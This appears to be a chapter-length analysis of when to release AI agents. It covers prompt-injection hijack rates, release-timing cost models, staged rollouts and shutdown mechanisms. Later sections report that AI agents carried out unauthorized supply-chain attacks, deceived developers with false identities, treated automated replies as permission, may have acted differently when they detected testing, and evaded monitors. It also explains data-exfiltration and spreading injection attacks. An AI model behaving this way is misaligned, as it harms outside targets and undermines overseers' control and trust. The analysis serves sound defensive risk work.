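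Outsiders usually can't repeat developers' tests. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the benchmarks in developers' system cards are private, which prevents anyone from establishing a standard way to track progress. Some secrecy is justified, since publishing working attacks would help criminals and let developers train on the test. But developers could keep the attacks private and still publish the number of attempts, the attacker's knowledge and budget, and which safeguards were on.

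Even one developer's figures may not be comparable from one document to the next. Anthropic's figure for browsing without safeguards rose from 8.0% for Opus 4.5 in November to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in May, but the attacks had become harder, so the increase doesn't mean that its models had become four times as vulnerable. Anthropic warns readers not to compare its new coding results with those in earlier cards for the same reason.

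The best comparisons put several models through one test at the same time. On the Gray Swan benchmark that Schneier on Security quotes, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Differences that large are unlikely to be chance. But Anthropic published them, and a shared test doesn't guarantee equal conditions. In a one-week contest that Gray Swan ran for Anthropic in 2026, the Claude models competed without their extra product safeguards, while other companies' models ran as customers would use them, with any safeguards those companies had added. If anything, this put Claude at a disadvantage, but it matters to buyers because the contest compared bare models with finished products.

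Measuring a model's general ability can't replace such a test. Across the Arena's models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between scores on a hard science exam and resistance to hijacking. They also found that attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools, the category closest to an email assistant, at 4.8% of attempts compared with 2.5% for coding agents. So the company can use published results to shortlist models, but it should then run each one in the company's own assistant, with the same tools and safeguards, and have the same people attack them all.

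## Weighing the cost of delay against the expected loss

The email assistant failed its test because 1.0% of hostile messages hijacked it. Suppose the engineers think six more weeks would reduce the rate to 0.2%, and the sales team estimates the delay would cost $600,000 in revenue. The company's criteria require it to wait, but the company wrote them without knowing what meeting them would cost. The executive who approves the release will want to know whether the wait is worth the lost revenue.

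### Why companies release early

Ross Anderson argues in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that much insecure software results from sensible business decisions. A program is often worth more to each user when more people use it. The first copy may cost millions and later copies almost nothing, and customers who have built their work around one product find it expensive to switch. Markets like this tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a company can gain more by releasing early than by making its product secure. Anderson calls releasing now and fixing the product by version three "perfectly rational behaviour" in many such markets.

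The argument applies only partly to the email assistant. The assistant does not become much more useful to each user as other people adopt it, and the computing for every message costs money. But a law firm that has connected its files and trained its staff will be reluctant to change suppliers, so a competitor that signs up the firm first may keep it as a customer.

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a firm that chooses when to release a buggy product and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. Once the firm has written a patch, sending it to another customer costs almost nothing, whereas a carmaker must repair each car separately. Patching is therefore a better investment in a large market, which gives the firm a reason to release early with more bugs and fix them later.

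A software monopolist in the model releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, probably because it cannot charge users for the full benefit of having the product sooner. The 2003 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* adds a competitor. The firm whose product customers value more then releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but spends more on patches.

An early release can benefit customers as well as the seller, but only if later patches work and the harm is limited until they arrive. Patches cannot undo some kinds of harm, such as the theft of a customer's tax return.

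### When to stop testing

In 1980 Okumoto and Goel published a formula for the cheapest time to stop testing a program and release it. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, restate it and try it out. It uses these quantities:

- a is the number of faults that testers would expect to find if they tested forever.
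- b is the rate at which they find each remaining fault.
- c₁ is the cost of fixing a fault during testing.
- c₂ is the higher cost of fixing a fault after release.
- c₃ is the cost of testing for one unit of time, such as a week.
- T is the time of release, and L is the end of the product's life.

Let m(t) be the expected number of faults found by time t. The model assumes that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number that remain:

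dm/dt = b(a − m)

If they start with none, the solution is m(t) = a(1 − e⁻ᵇᵗ). Testers find many faults at first and then fewer and fewer. The expected cost of releasing at time T is:

C(T) = c₁m(T) + c₂[m(L) − m(T)] + c₃T

The cost is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives:

ab(c₂ − c₁)e⁻ᵇᵀ = c₃

The left side is the saving from one more week of testing, because the team fixes faults before release instead of afterwards. The right side is the cost of that week. Solving for T gives the best release time:

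T* = (1/b) ln[ab(c₂ − c₁)/c₃]

Suppose a program has 200 faults, and testers find each at a rate of 0.1 a week. *Optimal Release Time for Software Systems Considering Cost, Testing-Effort, and Test Efficiency* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) puts the cost of a fix after release at about ten times the cost before it, so say a fix costs $1,000 before release and $10,000 after. If testing costs $18,000 a week, the best time to release is after about 23 weeks. By then about 20 faults remain and testers find about two a week. Fixing those two before release saves $18,000, which just covers the week's testing.

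Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009) point out in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* that c₃ can also include the cost of a late release. If that raises c₃ to $90,000, the best testing time falls to about seven weeks and about 100 faults remain. At $180,000 or more, the formula gives a best testing time of zero.

Nobody knows a and b in advance, so a company has to estimate them from the faults it has found so far. Nagaraju and Fiondella made these estimates at regular intervals on a published record of 397 faults. Releasing the first time the formula recommended it would have cost about 21% more than releasing at the best moment, which came much later. Waiting for another 20 estimates would have reduced the excess to about 5%. This result comes from a single data set, but it is a good reason not to release on the first favourable estimate.

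### When attackers keep finding new attacks

The formula assumes that the number of faults is finite and that each fix is permanent. In the models that Huang and Lyu describe, programmers remove each fault immediately and correctly, without introducing others. Deiva Preetha and Ramasamy (2016), in *Importance of Release Time Determination for Success in Software Development Projects*, object that ordinary programmers cannot always do this. The problem is worse with prompt injection, because an attacker can reword a blocked message.

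Suppose that testers discover k new attacks every week, however many they have already blocked, so m(t) = kt. Every week of testing then saves k(c₂ − c₁) and costs c₃. If the saving is larger than the cost, the company should never release, and if it is smaller, the company should release at once. There is no best date in between, because a week of testing avoids one week of exposure but does not reduce the rate at which new attacks are found.

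Awasthi and Chaudhary also give a less extreme curve, in which discoveries slow down but never stop:

m(t) = (1/θ) ln(λθt + 1)

Here λ is the initial rate of discovery and θ determines how quickly it falls. This curve can still produce a best release date, but the total number of attacks has no upper limit, so a company would have to pay to find and block them for as long as it ran the product.

Defenders also cannot count on finding the attacks that criminals will use. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug. Anderson says a defender with ten million hours finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of finding the attacker's bug among them. But his inputs give 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance, which makes the defender's position even worse.

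Anderson mentions some remedies, such as a single fix that removes a whole group of bugs. Hijack rates have fallen in recent Claude models, which suggests that better training can similarly block many prompt injections at once, though not all of them. The email company can therefore hope for an improvement in six weeks, but it should not assume that another six weeks would bring the same improvement.

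### The cost of the six-week delay

To compare the two choices, suppose that attackers send the assistant's users 1,000 hostile messages a month and that each hijack costs $20,000. All these figures are invented. If the company releases now, the expected loss from hijacks over six weeks, or 1.5 months, is:

1,000 × 1.5 × 1.0% × $20,000 = $300,000

Waiting costs $600,000, so releasing now is cheaper.

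The improvement to 0.2% does not affect this comparison if the engineers could finish it just as quickly after the release, because the assistant would reach 0.2% in six weeks either way and the costs after that would be the same. But the engineers would also have other work once the assistant had 50,000 customers. Every extra month at 1.0% instead of 0.2% costs $160,000, so if the release delayed the fix by two months, the expected loss would rise to $620,000 and waiting would be slightly cheaper.

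An average of $20,000 per hijack also leaves out the possibility of a disaster. A hijacked assistant could forward the hostile message to the user's contacts, whose own assistants would read it and forward it again. Suppose that there is a 0.5% chance each month of an outbreak that costs $100 million. Over six weeks, this adds:

1.5 × 0.5% × $100,000,000 = $750,000

In that case, releasing now has an expected cost of $1.05 million, so waiting is cheaper. If the company released now, it would still have a better than 99% chance of getting through the six weeks without an outbreak, so the absence of one would not show that the decision had been right.

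On the same figures, releasing after the six weeks could also lose money. The assistant earns $400,000 a month. At a hijack rate of 0.2%, ordinary hijacks would cost $40,000 a month, but an unchanged 0.5% chance of an outbreak would cost another $500,000 on average. The company would then expect to lose $140,000 a month, and the argument for the first delay would justify delaying indefinitely. For the release to be worthwhile, the work done during the delay must also reduce the monthly chance of an outbreak to below 0.36%.

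If that chance fell in proportion to the hijack rate, it would be 0.1%, and the total expected loss would be a comfortable $140,000 a month. But a better filter might not reduce the chance nearly that much, since a single wording that gets past it could start an outbreak. Before agreeing to wait, the executive should ask what the engineers will do about attacks that spread, as well as about the average hijack rate.

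### Releasing to a tenth of the users

The company could release the assistant to 10% of its users during the six weeks. It would forgo 90% of the revenue, or $540,000, and expect to lose $30,000 to ordinary hijacks. If the large loss is proportional to the number of users, it adds $75,000, for a total of $645,000, which is worse than waiting.

An outbreak that spreads between users may shrink faster than that. With a tenth as many users, there are a tenth as many assistants to hijack, and each can reach only about a tenth as many others. If the large loss grows with the square of the number of users, it falls to 1% of its full size and adds only $7,500. The total is then $577,500, slightly less than the cost of waiting.

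For a release to any share f of the users, the expected cost is:

$600,000(1 − f) + $300,000f + $750,000fⁿ

where n is 1 for a proportional loss and 2 for a loss that grows with the square. With n = 1, the cost rises in a straight line as users are added, so a partial release can never beat both waiting and releasing to everyone. With n = 2, the best share is 20%, at a cost of $570,000.

A smaller release reduces the expected loss most when damage grows faster than the number of users. The company also needs to choose users who rarely write to one another. If it picked 5,000 employees of a single firm, an attack could spread among them almost as easily as in a full release.

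Even the best share saves only $30,000 compared with waiting, which is much less than the uncertainty in the inputs. Removing the function that lets an attack spread could save more. If an assistant that only drafts messages earned two-thirds of the full revenue, the company would lose $200,000 over six weeks. If the restriction prevented outbreaks but ordinary hijacks still cost $300,000, the total cost would be $500,000.

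### Which guesses decide the answer

The table changes one input at a time. Except in the first row, it includes the possibility of an outbreak.

| Assumption | Expected cost of releasing now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outbreak is possible | $300,000 | $600,000 | Release |
| The original figures | $1,050,000 | $600,000 | Wait |
| The true hijack rate is 0.5% | $900,000 | $600,000 | Wait |
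| The true hijack rate is 1.7% | $1,260,000 | $600,000 | Wait |
| The monthly chance of an outbreak is 0.1% | $450,000 | $600,000 | Release |
| An outbreak costs $30 million | $525,000 | $600,000 | Release |
| Waiting also loses 5% of users for two years | $1,050,000 | $1,080,000 | Release |

The company estimated from its test that the hijack rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7%, and the decision is the same at both ends of that range. But the decision does depend on inputs the company guessed, such as the number of hostile messages. If there were 100 a day instead of 1,000 a month, ordinary hijacks alone would cost about $900,000 in six weeks, and waiting would be cheaper even without the risk of an outbreak.

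Releasing and waiting cost the same if the monthly chance of an outbreak is 0.2%. No test before release can show whether the actual chance is higher or lower. To be 95% confident that it was lower, the company would need about 1,500 months (125 years) of operation without an outbreak.

The calculation is still useful because it narrows the argument from whether the assistant is "safe enough" to whether the monthly chance of an outbreak is above or below 0.2%. The executive can ask several people who know the system for their answers and reasons. If they disagree, she should not treat the $1.05 million as a finding. She also shouldn't use a favourable total to overrule the failed test, since someone who wants to launch can usually choose a guess that produces one.

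### Costs that fall on other people

A company may not be able to pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose the email company is worth $10 million. An outbreak would bankrupt it, but its owners could lose no more than $10 million. To them, the expected cost of the outbreak is $75,000 instead of $750,000. Releasing now appears to cost $375,000, so they would prefer to release, and the users and their correspondents would bear most of the remaining risk.

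Anderson gives an example of how liability affects security. When American customers disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security.

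*Patching the Cloud*, a paper on release timing, notes that sellers who run software on their own servers bear a larger share of the costs of defects than sellers whose customers install it, because they must deal with crashes and repairs themselves. This gives them a better incentive to consider those costs before release. But they don't have to pay when an assistant sends a client's confidential letter to a stranger, unless a contract or the law requires it.

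Delay also costs users. If the assistant is worth $12 a month to users who pay $8, they lose $300,000 in benefit over a six-week delay. Adding that to the lost revenue brings the cost of waiting to $900,000, still less than the $1.05 million for releasing now. A company that counts harm to people outside it should also count the benefit to them, but it should not use its customers' gains to excuse losses to people who never chose the product.

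### What safeguards cost to run

Some safeguards cost money for as long as the system runs. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing required. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything concerning. In August 2026 OpenAI made the monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. It had already applied the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

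When a laboratory is short of computing power, the overhead of monitoring also slows its work. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed, a six-week training run takes a little over seven weeks on the same machines. This gives the laboratory a reason to monitor only the models it considers dangerous, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack.

The 20% is one company's figure for its own models, and monitoring could cost the email company more or less. If the assistant's computing cost $100,000 a month and monitoring added 20%, the company would pay another $20,000 a month. At a hijack rate of 1.0%, the company expects ten hijacks a month, and preventing one of them would cover the monthly cost of monitoring.

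A safeguard that costs the company little can still be expensive for its users. Suppose the 50,000 users each approve ten messages a day and spend five seconds on each one. Over 20 working days, that is almost 14,000 hours. At $30 an hour, their time is worth about $417,000, which is more than the company earns from the assistant in a month. Asking for approval only when a message goes to a new recipient or contains a file would save most of that time, and users might read the requests more carefully.

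### When a competitor releases first

A laboratory can lose more by delaying a release once a competitor has released its own model, and some laboratories' rules allow for this. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support its claim that they are.

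The argument for the clause is that safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can easily use another model. If a criminal can get the same help with a weapon from an unprotected model, OpenAI's refusal may only send the criminal to a competitor. Keeping the strictest safeguards would still inconvenience legitimate users, with little benefit to the public.

However, a second unprotected model may help attackers who could not use the first, and attackers may be able to do things with both models that they could not do with either one. Several developers could each decide that their own change added little risk, even if the changes added a lot of risk in total. The clause prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it allows the least careful developer to influence everyone else's standards. OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions hold.

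The argument for relaxing safeguards does not work for prompt injection. A criminal looking for help can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, but stealing a particular user's files requires attacking the assistant that user has. If a company releases an insecure email assistant, it puts its own customers at risk even if a competitor has already released one.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. One reasonable argument for this is that if a careful laboratory stops and the others continue, the public may face much the same dangers a few months later from less careful developers. The laboratory that stopped would also have less money for safety research and less influence over its competitors.

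But a pause can also influence competitors. Their customers, employees and governments may ask why they have not paused too, and a promise made in advance gives them time to prepare. Without the promise, a laboratory under commercial pressure can always justify continuing by pointing to a competitor that has not paused. This supports Nathan Calvin's objection to the change. OpenAI's clause is better in that it states in advance what would justify an exception and what the company would have to disclose. Anthropic could have added a similar exception to its promise and kept the rest.

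### Thresholds shared between laboratories

A laboratory that will not pause alone may agree to pause if its competitor does too. Suppose that pausing alone would cost a laboratory $2 billion, mostly in customers lost to its only competitor, while a joint pause would cost each of them $500 million. Suppose also that each pause would prevent $1.5 billion in expected harm to the public. A laboratory that cared as much about the public's losses as its own would refuse to pause alone but agree to a joint pause. However, once its competitor had stopped, it could win customers by continuing, so each laboratory would need a way to check that the other had paused.

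In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed common standards that, according to the Greek news site Infocom, would combine OpenAI's capability thresholds with a limit on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. The limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved.

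OpenAI says that shared standards would keep more careful companies from being at a competitive disadvantage. It cites its own recent pause, when it had to stop training without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. Dario Amodei had presented legislative proposals on the pace of AI development hours earlier, so the heads of two competing laboratories were asking for rules that would bind other companies as well as their own.

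OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. This is a sensible place to start, since without monitoring a developer cannot tell whether its other safeguards are working.

Perplexity, the proposed measure of capability, is less convincing, even though OpenAI would combine it with other tests. Jakub Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 200, the first might have a perplexity of 16 and the second 4. An outside body could correct for this by measuring uncertainty per character on a text that none of the developers had seen.

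Even with that correction, perplexity would miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, a problem Pachocki also acknowledges. A developer could make a model much better at hacking by letting it reason for longer, without crossing the threshold. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because the figures come from its internal code.

The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what role governments would have. Without enforcement, a laboratory would still have to trust that its competitors had stopped. The standards would also have little effect on a developer that never signed them, and another company could cite that developer's models to invoke the competitor clause. A law could bind every developer in one country, but applying a threshold to all the leading laboratories would also require agreement between governments.

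## Releasing in stages or with restricted functions

In a staged release, the email company would start with a small share of its 50,000 users, or with few of the assistant's functions, and expand the release when set conditions are met. A smaller release may save little money, as the cost comparison showed, but it can give the company evidence from real inboxes before the company risks the largest losses.

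### Five ways to restrict a release

A small pilot limits how many people a failure can hurt before somebody notices it. It also slows attacks that spread from one user's assistant to another's. But each person in the pilot is as easy to attack as in a full release, and losing their tax papers, for example, would harm them just as much.

Vetting users reduces misuse. Through a programme called Daybreak Blue, OpenAI relaxes some safeguards for people who defend computer systems once it has checked who they are. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a small program that proves attackers could use a flaw) under the standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Vetting does little against prompt injection, where the user is the victim and the attacker never applies for an account. It also fails if a criminal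 takes over a vetted account, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security.

Removing functions limits the harm of a successful attack, whoever the attacker is. If an email assistant can only draft messages, an attacker who hijacks it cannot make it email a file to a stranger. The hijacked assistant can still write a misleading draft, which the user may send. Engineers also have to find every way data can leave the system. For example, an assistant without a send function can still leak text if it displays images from the web, because an attacker can make it put the text in the address of an image it requests from the attacker's server.

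Requiring confirmation makes the agent stop and ask before certain actions. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes likely. The table shows the share of tests in which each unwanted outcome occurred, without and then with a policy that told the model when to ask.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
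| Any | 18.8% and 8.0% | 3.4% and 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% and 7.4% | 6.8% and 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% and 8.8% | 4.3% and 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% and 8.4% | 1.7% and 1.4% |

The policy helped the older model a great deal, especially with purchases. It did not reduce Astra's data leaks, perhaps because a model requests permission only when it recognises that an action needs it. An attacker who hijacks the model may also be able to override the policy, because it is only an instruction to the model. The email company should therefore put the confirmation step in ordinary software between the model and the mail server, where hidden text cannot remove it. A tired user may still approve the wrong message.

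Closer monitoring shortens an attack but rarely prevents the first harmful action. OpenAI's monitor for Astra runs while the agent works, and OpenAI warns that the agent may do harm before the monitor intervenes. Coverage also depends on how a customer connects to the model. For some API requests, OpenAI can send an alert but cannot link the requests into one conversation or automatically pause that conversation.

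### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025 Anthropic began piloting Claude for Chrome, its browser extension, with a limited group of subscribers to its Max plan. Anthropic wanted to learn from real browsing, which its own tests could not fully reproduce, and said it would widen access as its safeguards and its confidence in them improved. The pilot also restricted what the extension could do. Users chose which sites it could work on, and it needed their permission before risky actions such as making a purchase.

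In November Anthropic moved the extension from research preview to beta and opened it to everyone on the Max plan. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* attributes the wider release to a new model, Opus 4.5, and better safeguards, which had reduced the success rate of its automated attacks to about 1%.

The post does not include a rate that the extension had to reach, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic had already set a limit that 1% met or decided afterwards that 1% was good enough. The extension had also changed since August. The pilot could show how people used a browser agent and what they let it do, but evidence that the new version resisted attacks had to come mostly from new tests.

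Anthropic ran those tests itself with an automated attacker, although it says in the same post that human researchers consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. The best outside evidence from that time comes from Gray Swan's public contest, where people broke Opus 4.5 at least once in about a third of the scenarios, but they were attacking the model, not the extension with its added classifiers. The case for the wider release would have been stronger if outsiders had attacked the finished product first.

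### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic relied on vetting when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing in April 2026. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that defenders should have it first, so they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous output of models of this class before offering them widely, and it planned to test these safeguards first on a less risky model.

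The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. One test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step break-in at a company network. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The model did not complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. These results support Anthropic's caution, but The Last Ones had no active defenders, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes it as a small, weakly defended network.

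Restricting one model gives defenders time only until other developers catch up. Within weeks, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed The Last Ones, in two of ten attempts. AISI later estimated that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Defenders who receive a model early should therefore expect to have months to use it, and the developer should ask them at each stage how many of the flaws they have repaired.

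An incident at AISI showed that vetting users' identities and intentions does not stop agents from acting without permission, even if the users are honest. AISI is a trusted tester, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. On 28 July 2026, it noticed data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with software that the victims will install.

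### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used all five kinds of restriction for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

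On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and explained in *Path to Astra* why it still considered a release acceptable. OpenAI was concerned about two dangers. The first was that criminals would use the model to attack well-protected systems, so OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks for cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also made Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considered risky. The second danger was that the model would attack something without permission, so OpenAI added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

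OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, starting with organisations in the Daybreak programme. Most paying customers were to follow within days. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI excluded users of the free version and the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to Daybreak Blue. It would widen access further only with more precise safeguards and stronger verification, accountability and monitoring. These are sensible aims, but an outsider could not use them to check whether OpenAI was ready to widen access.

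Independent testers confirmed that Astra was much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the security company Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, and it solved 86, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra did not break any fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's average success rate on long attack scenarios was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. Four other companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

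The evidence on whether Astra stays within its instructions is less consistent. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in about 55% of runs, and Astra never did. AISI got the opposite ranking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI tested Astra before its release, in a simulated internet and with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its task 29.2% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6.3% of the time, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

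AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A confirmation step may therefore provide no protection if a company connects the agent to an automatic approver.

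Both results can be right. OpenAI's test had two planted targets in one kind of task, and OpenAI has acknowledged that a rate of zero there is weak evidence about other situations. Astra may also have detected that AISI's internet was simulated and behaved differently as a result, which AISI calls the main limitation of its results. The standard safeguards are meant to block these attacks, so the 29.2% rate is not an estimate of what customers will experience, but it does indicate how much depends on those safeguards. AISI published the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after the rollout began, too late for the first customers to consider it.

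A later AISI test supports the decision to restrict Astra's cyber functions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra, again without safeguards, took over a simulated company network that was much better protected in every completed run. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and few criminals could hire a person with these skills for that amount. However, no security team was defending the network, and a mistake in its router gave the model a better starting position than AISI had intended.

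OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI set stricter default limits on cyber requests for the new model. OpenAI admits that these limits make it less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work. The new model had also been easier to jailbreak in early tests. A company planning a staged release should expect some versions to be worse than the last in some ways, and should avoid promising customers that each version will do more.

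### What makes a stage informative

A stage is worth having only if the failures the company fears would probably occur during it and the company would notice them. Suppose the email company starts with 5,000 users. At the rate assumed in the cost comparison, they receive 100 hostile messages a month in total. If 1% of these hijack the assistant, the company should expect one hijack in the first month, but there is a 37% chance that none occurs. If only half of all hijacks show up in its logs, the chance that the company sees none that month rises to 61%.

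The pilot must receive about 300 hostile messages, which takes three months at this rate, to have a 95% chance of at least one hijack. If the logs miss half of all hijacks, it needs about 600 messages and six months to have the same chance of recording one. The company could shorten this by sending harmless imitation attacks to pilot users who have agreed to receive them. A small pilot reveals common problems quickly. If the filter wrongly blocks one ordinary email in a hundred, some of the 5,000 users will complain within a day.

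The logs have to record failures that no user would report. AISI noticed its incident because it was monitoring the traffic leaving its systems, and its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. An agent or attacker trying to hide the agent's activity has less control over a record kept outside the model. Such a record matters more with Astra than with its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to.

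Finally, the stage needs a date on which a named person decides whether to widen the release, repeat the stage or withdraw the product. Without a set date, a pilot tends to grow through small exceptions, as a salesperson adds one important customer and then another. The decision should also require a minimum amount of evidence. If only 40 hostile messages have arrived by that date, the pilot has not yet tested the assistant, and that person should extend it or send more imitation attacks.

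### Why a quiet pilot can mislead

Extending a pilot will not reveal attacks if attackers are ignoring it because it is small. Suppose it costs a criminal $10,000 to develop an attack on the assistant, and each hijacked inbox is worth $50. He sends one message to every user and hijacks 1% of them. With 5,000 users he would earn $2,500, so the attack isn't worth developing. With 50,000 users he would earn $25,000, and the attack becomes profitable. On these figures, he starts when the assistant passes 20,000 users, however long the company has run its pilot without trouble.

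A company cannot predict the losses from a full release by scaling up the losses from a pilot. The number of hostile messages per user may rise as the product becomes better known, and the attacks may become more skilful. People who volunteer for an experimental product are also probably more alert than the average customer, and the company may have asked them to keep sensitive accounts away from it.

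Skilled testers can find flaws that stay hidden during a period without incidents. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) attacked ChatGPT Agent after its release. CAISI found two new software flaws, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections in the product. It then combined them with an agent hijack. The full attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. Ordinary use would have been very unlikely to reveal this attack, because it required deliberately combining three weaknesses.

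The email company should therefore pay people to attack the pilot version, since criminals don't yet have an incentive to. It could offer $10,000 for a hijack that sends a file out of a dummy account. If several capable people try for a month and fail, that is much better evidence that the system is secure than a month in which nobody tried.

### Making a release reversible

A staged release also has to be reversible, which first requires a stop mechanism that staff have tested on the running product. OpenAI can stop its research models in 35 seconds with a system called Control Room. According to 日本時事新聞, the stop acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to put an off switch in a program. If Control Room fails, the output of the most advanced models stops too. The stop takes 35 seconds because those computers store the permission to run for a short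 time before checking it again, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

This is a good design, but the 35 seconds apply to research workloads and are not guaranteed for ChatGPT or for products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. They cover only the time from when someone gives the order to when the model stops producing output. An agent that sends two emails a second could send another 70 in that time, and stopping the model would not recall those emails.

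To shut down the email assistant, the company has to stop the model, cancel queued messages, and withdraw the assistant's access to users' accounts in case an attacker has obtained that access. It should also be able to switch off sending or file search separately. An engineer who can only shut down the whole service may wait for more evidence before acting, but switching off sending for an hour does little harm if the alarm is false.

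The second requirement is an earlier version to return to. Because the company rents its model, it should check that the laboratory will keep the older version available. It should also check that the older version can read data the new one has saved. Then it should run the current attacks against the older version, because going back may remove a new weakness but restore an old one. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, resisted hijacking better than Opus 4.8 when operating a computer, but worse when browsing. If no earlier version is safe, the company can return to a simpler product, such as an email program with the assistant switched off.

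When the assistant stops, the company also needs to tell users that messages they expected it to send may not have gone out. After a hijack, the company needs to tell them what the assistant sent and to whom, and it may need to warn the recipients. The company should write these notices before the release and, when they are needed, send them through a channel that does not depend on the assistant. Some losses are permanent, such as a stranger getting a copy of a tax return, so the company should leave the functions that can cause them until last.

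### Whether warnings pass the risk to users

A company can restrict a release by leaving a dangerous feature off until the user turns it on. Critics object that this restricts very little and mainly lets the company blame the user. Microsoft's Windows agents are a good test of this objection. In late 2025 Microsoft began testing agents that could work with files and applications on a user's computer. It left them off by default and warned that hidden instructions in a document or on the screen could lead an agent to steal data or install malicious software. It advised people to understand these risks before turning the agents on.

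There is a reasonable case for releasing the features with a warning, as Microsoft did. The warning was accurate and the features were optional. Saying nothing would have treated users worse, and a company that waited for a complete fix to prompt injection might never release an agent. Microsoft also gave agents their own accounts, separate from the user's, and limited which folders they could reach, which reduces the harm even for users who never read the warning.

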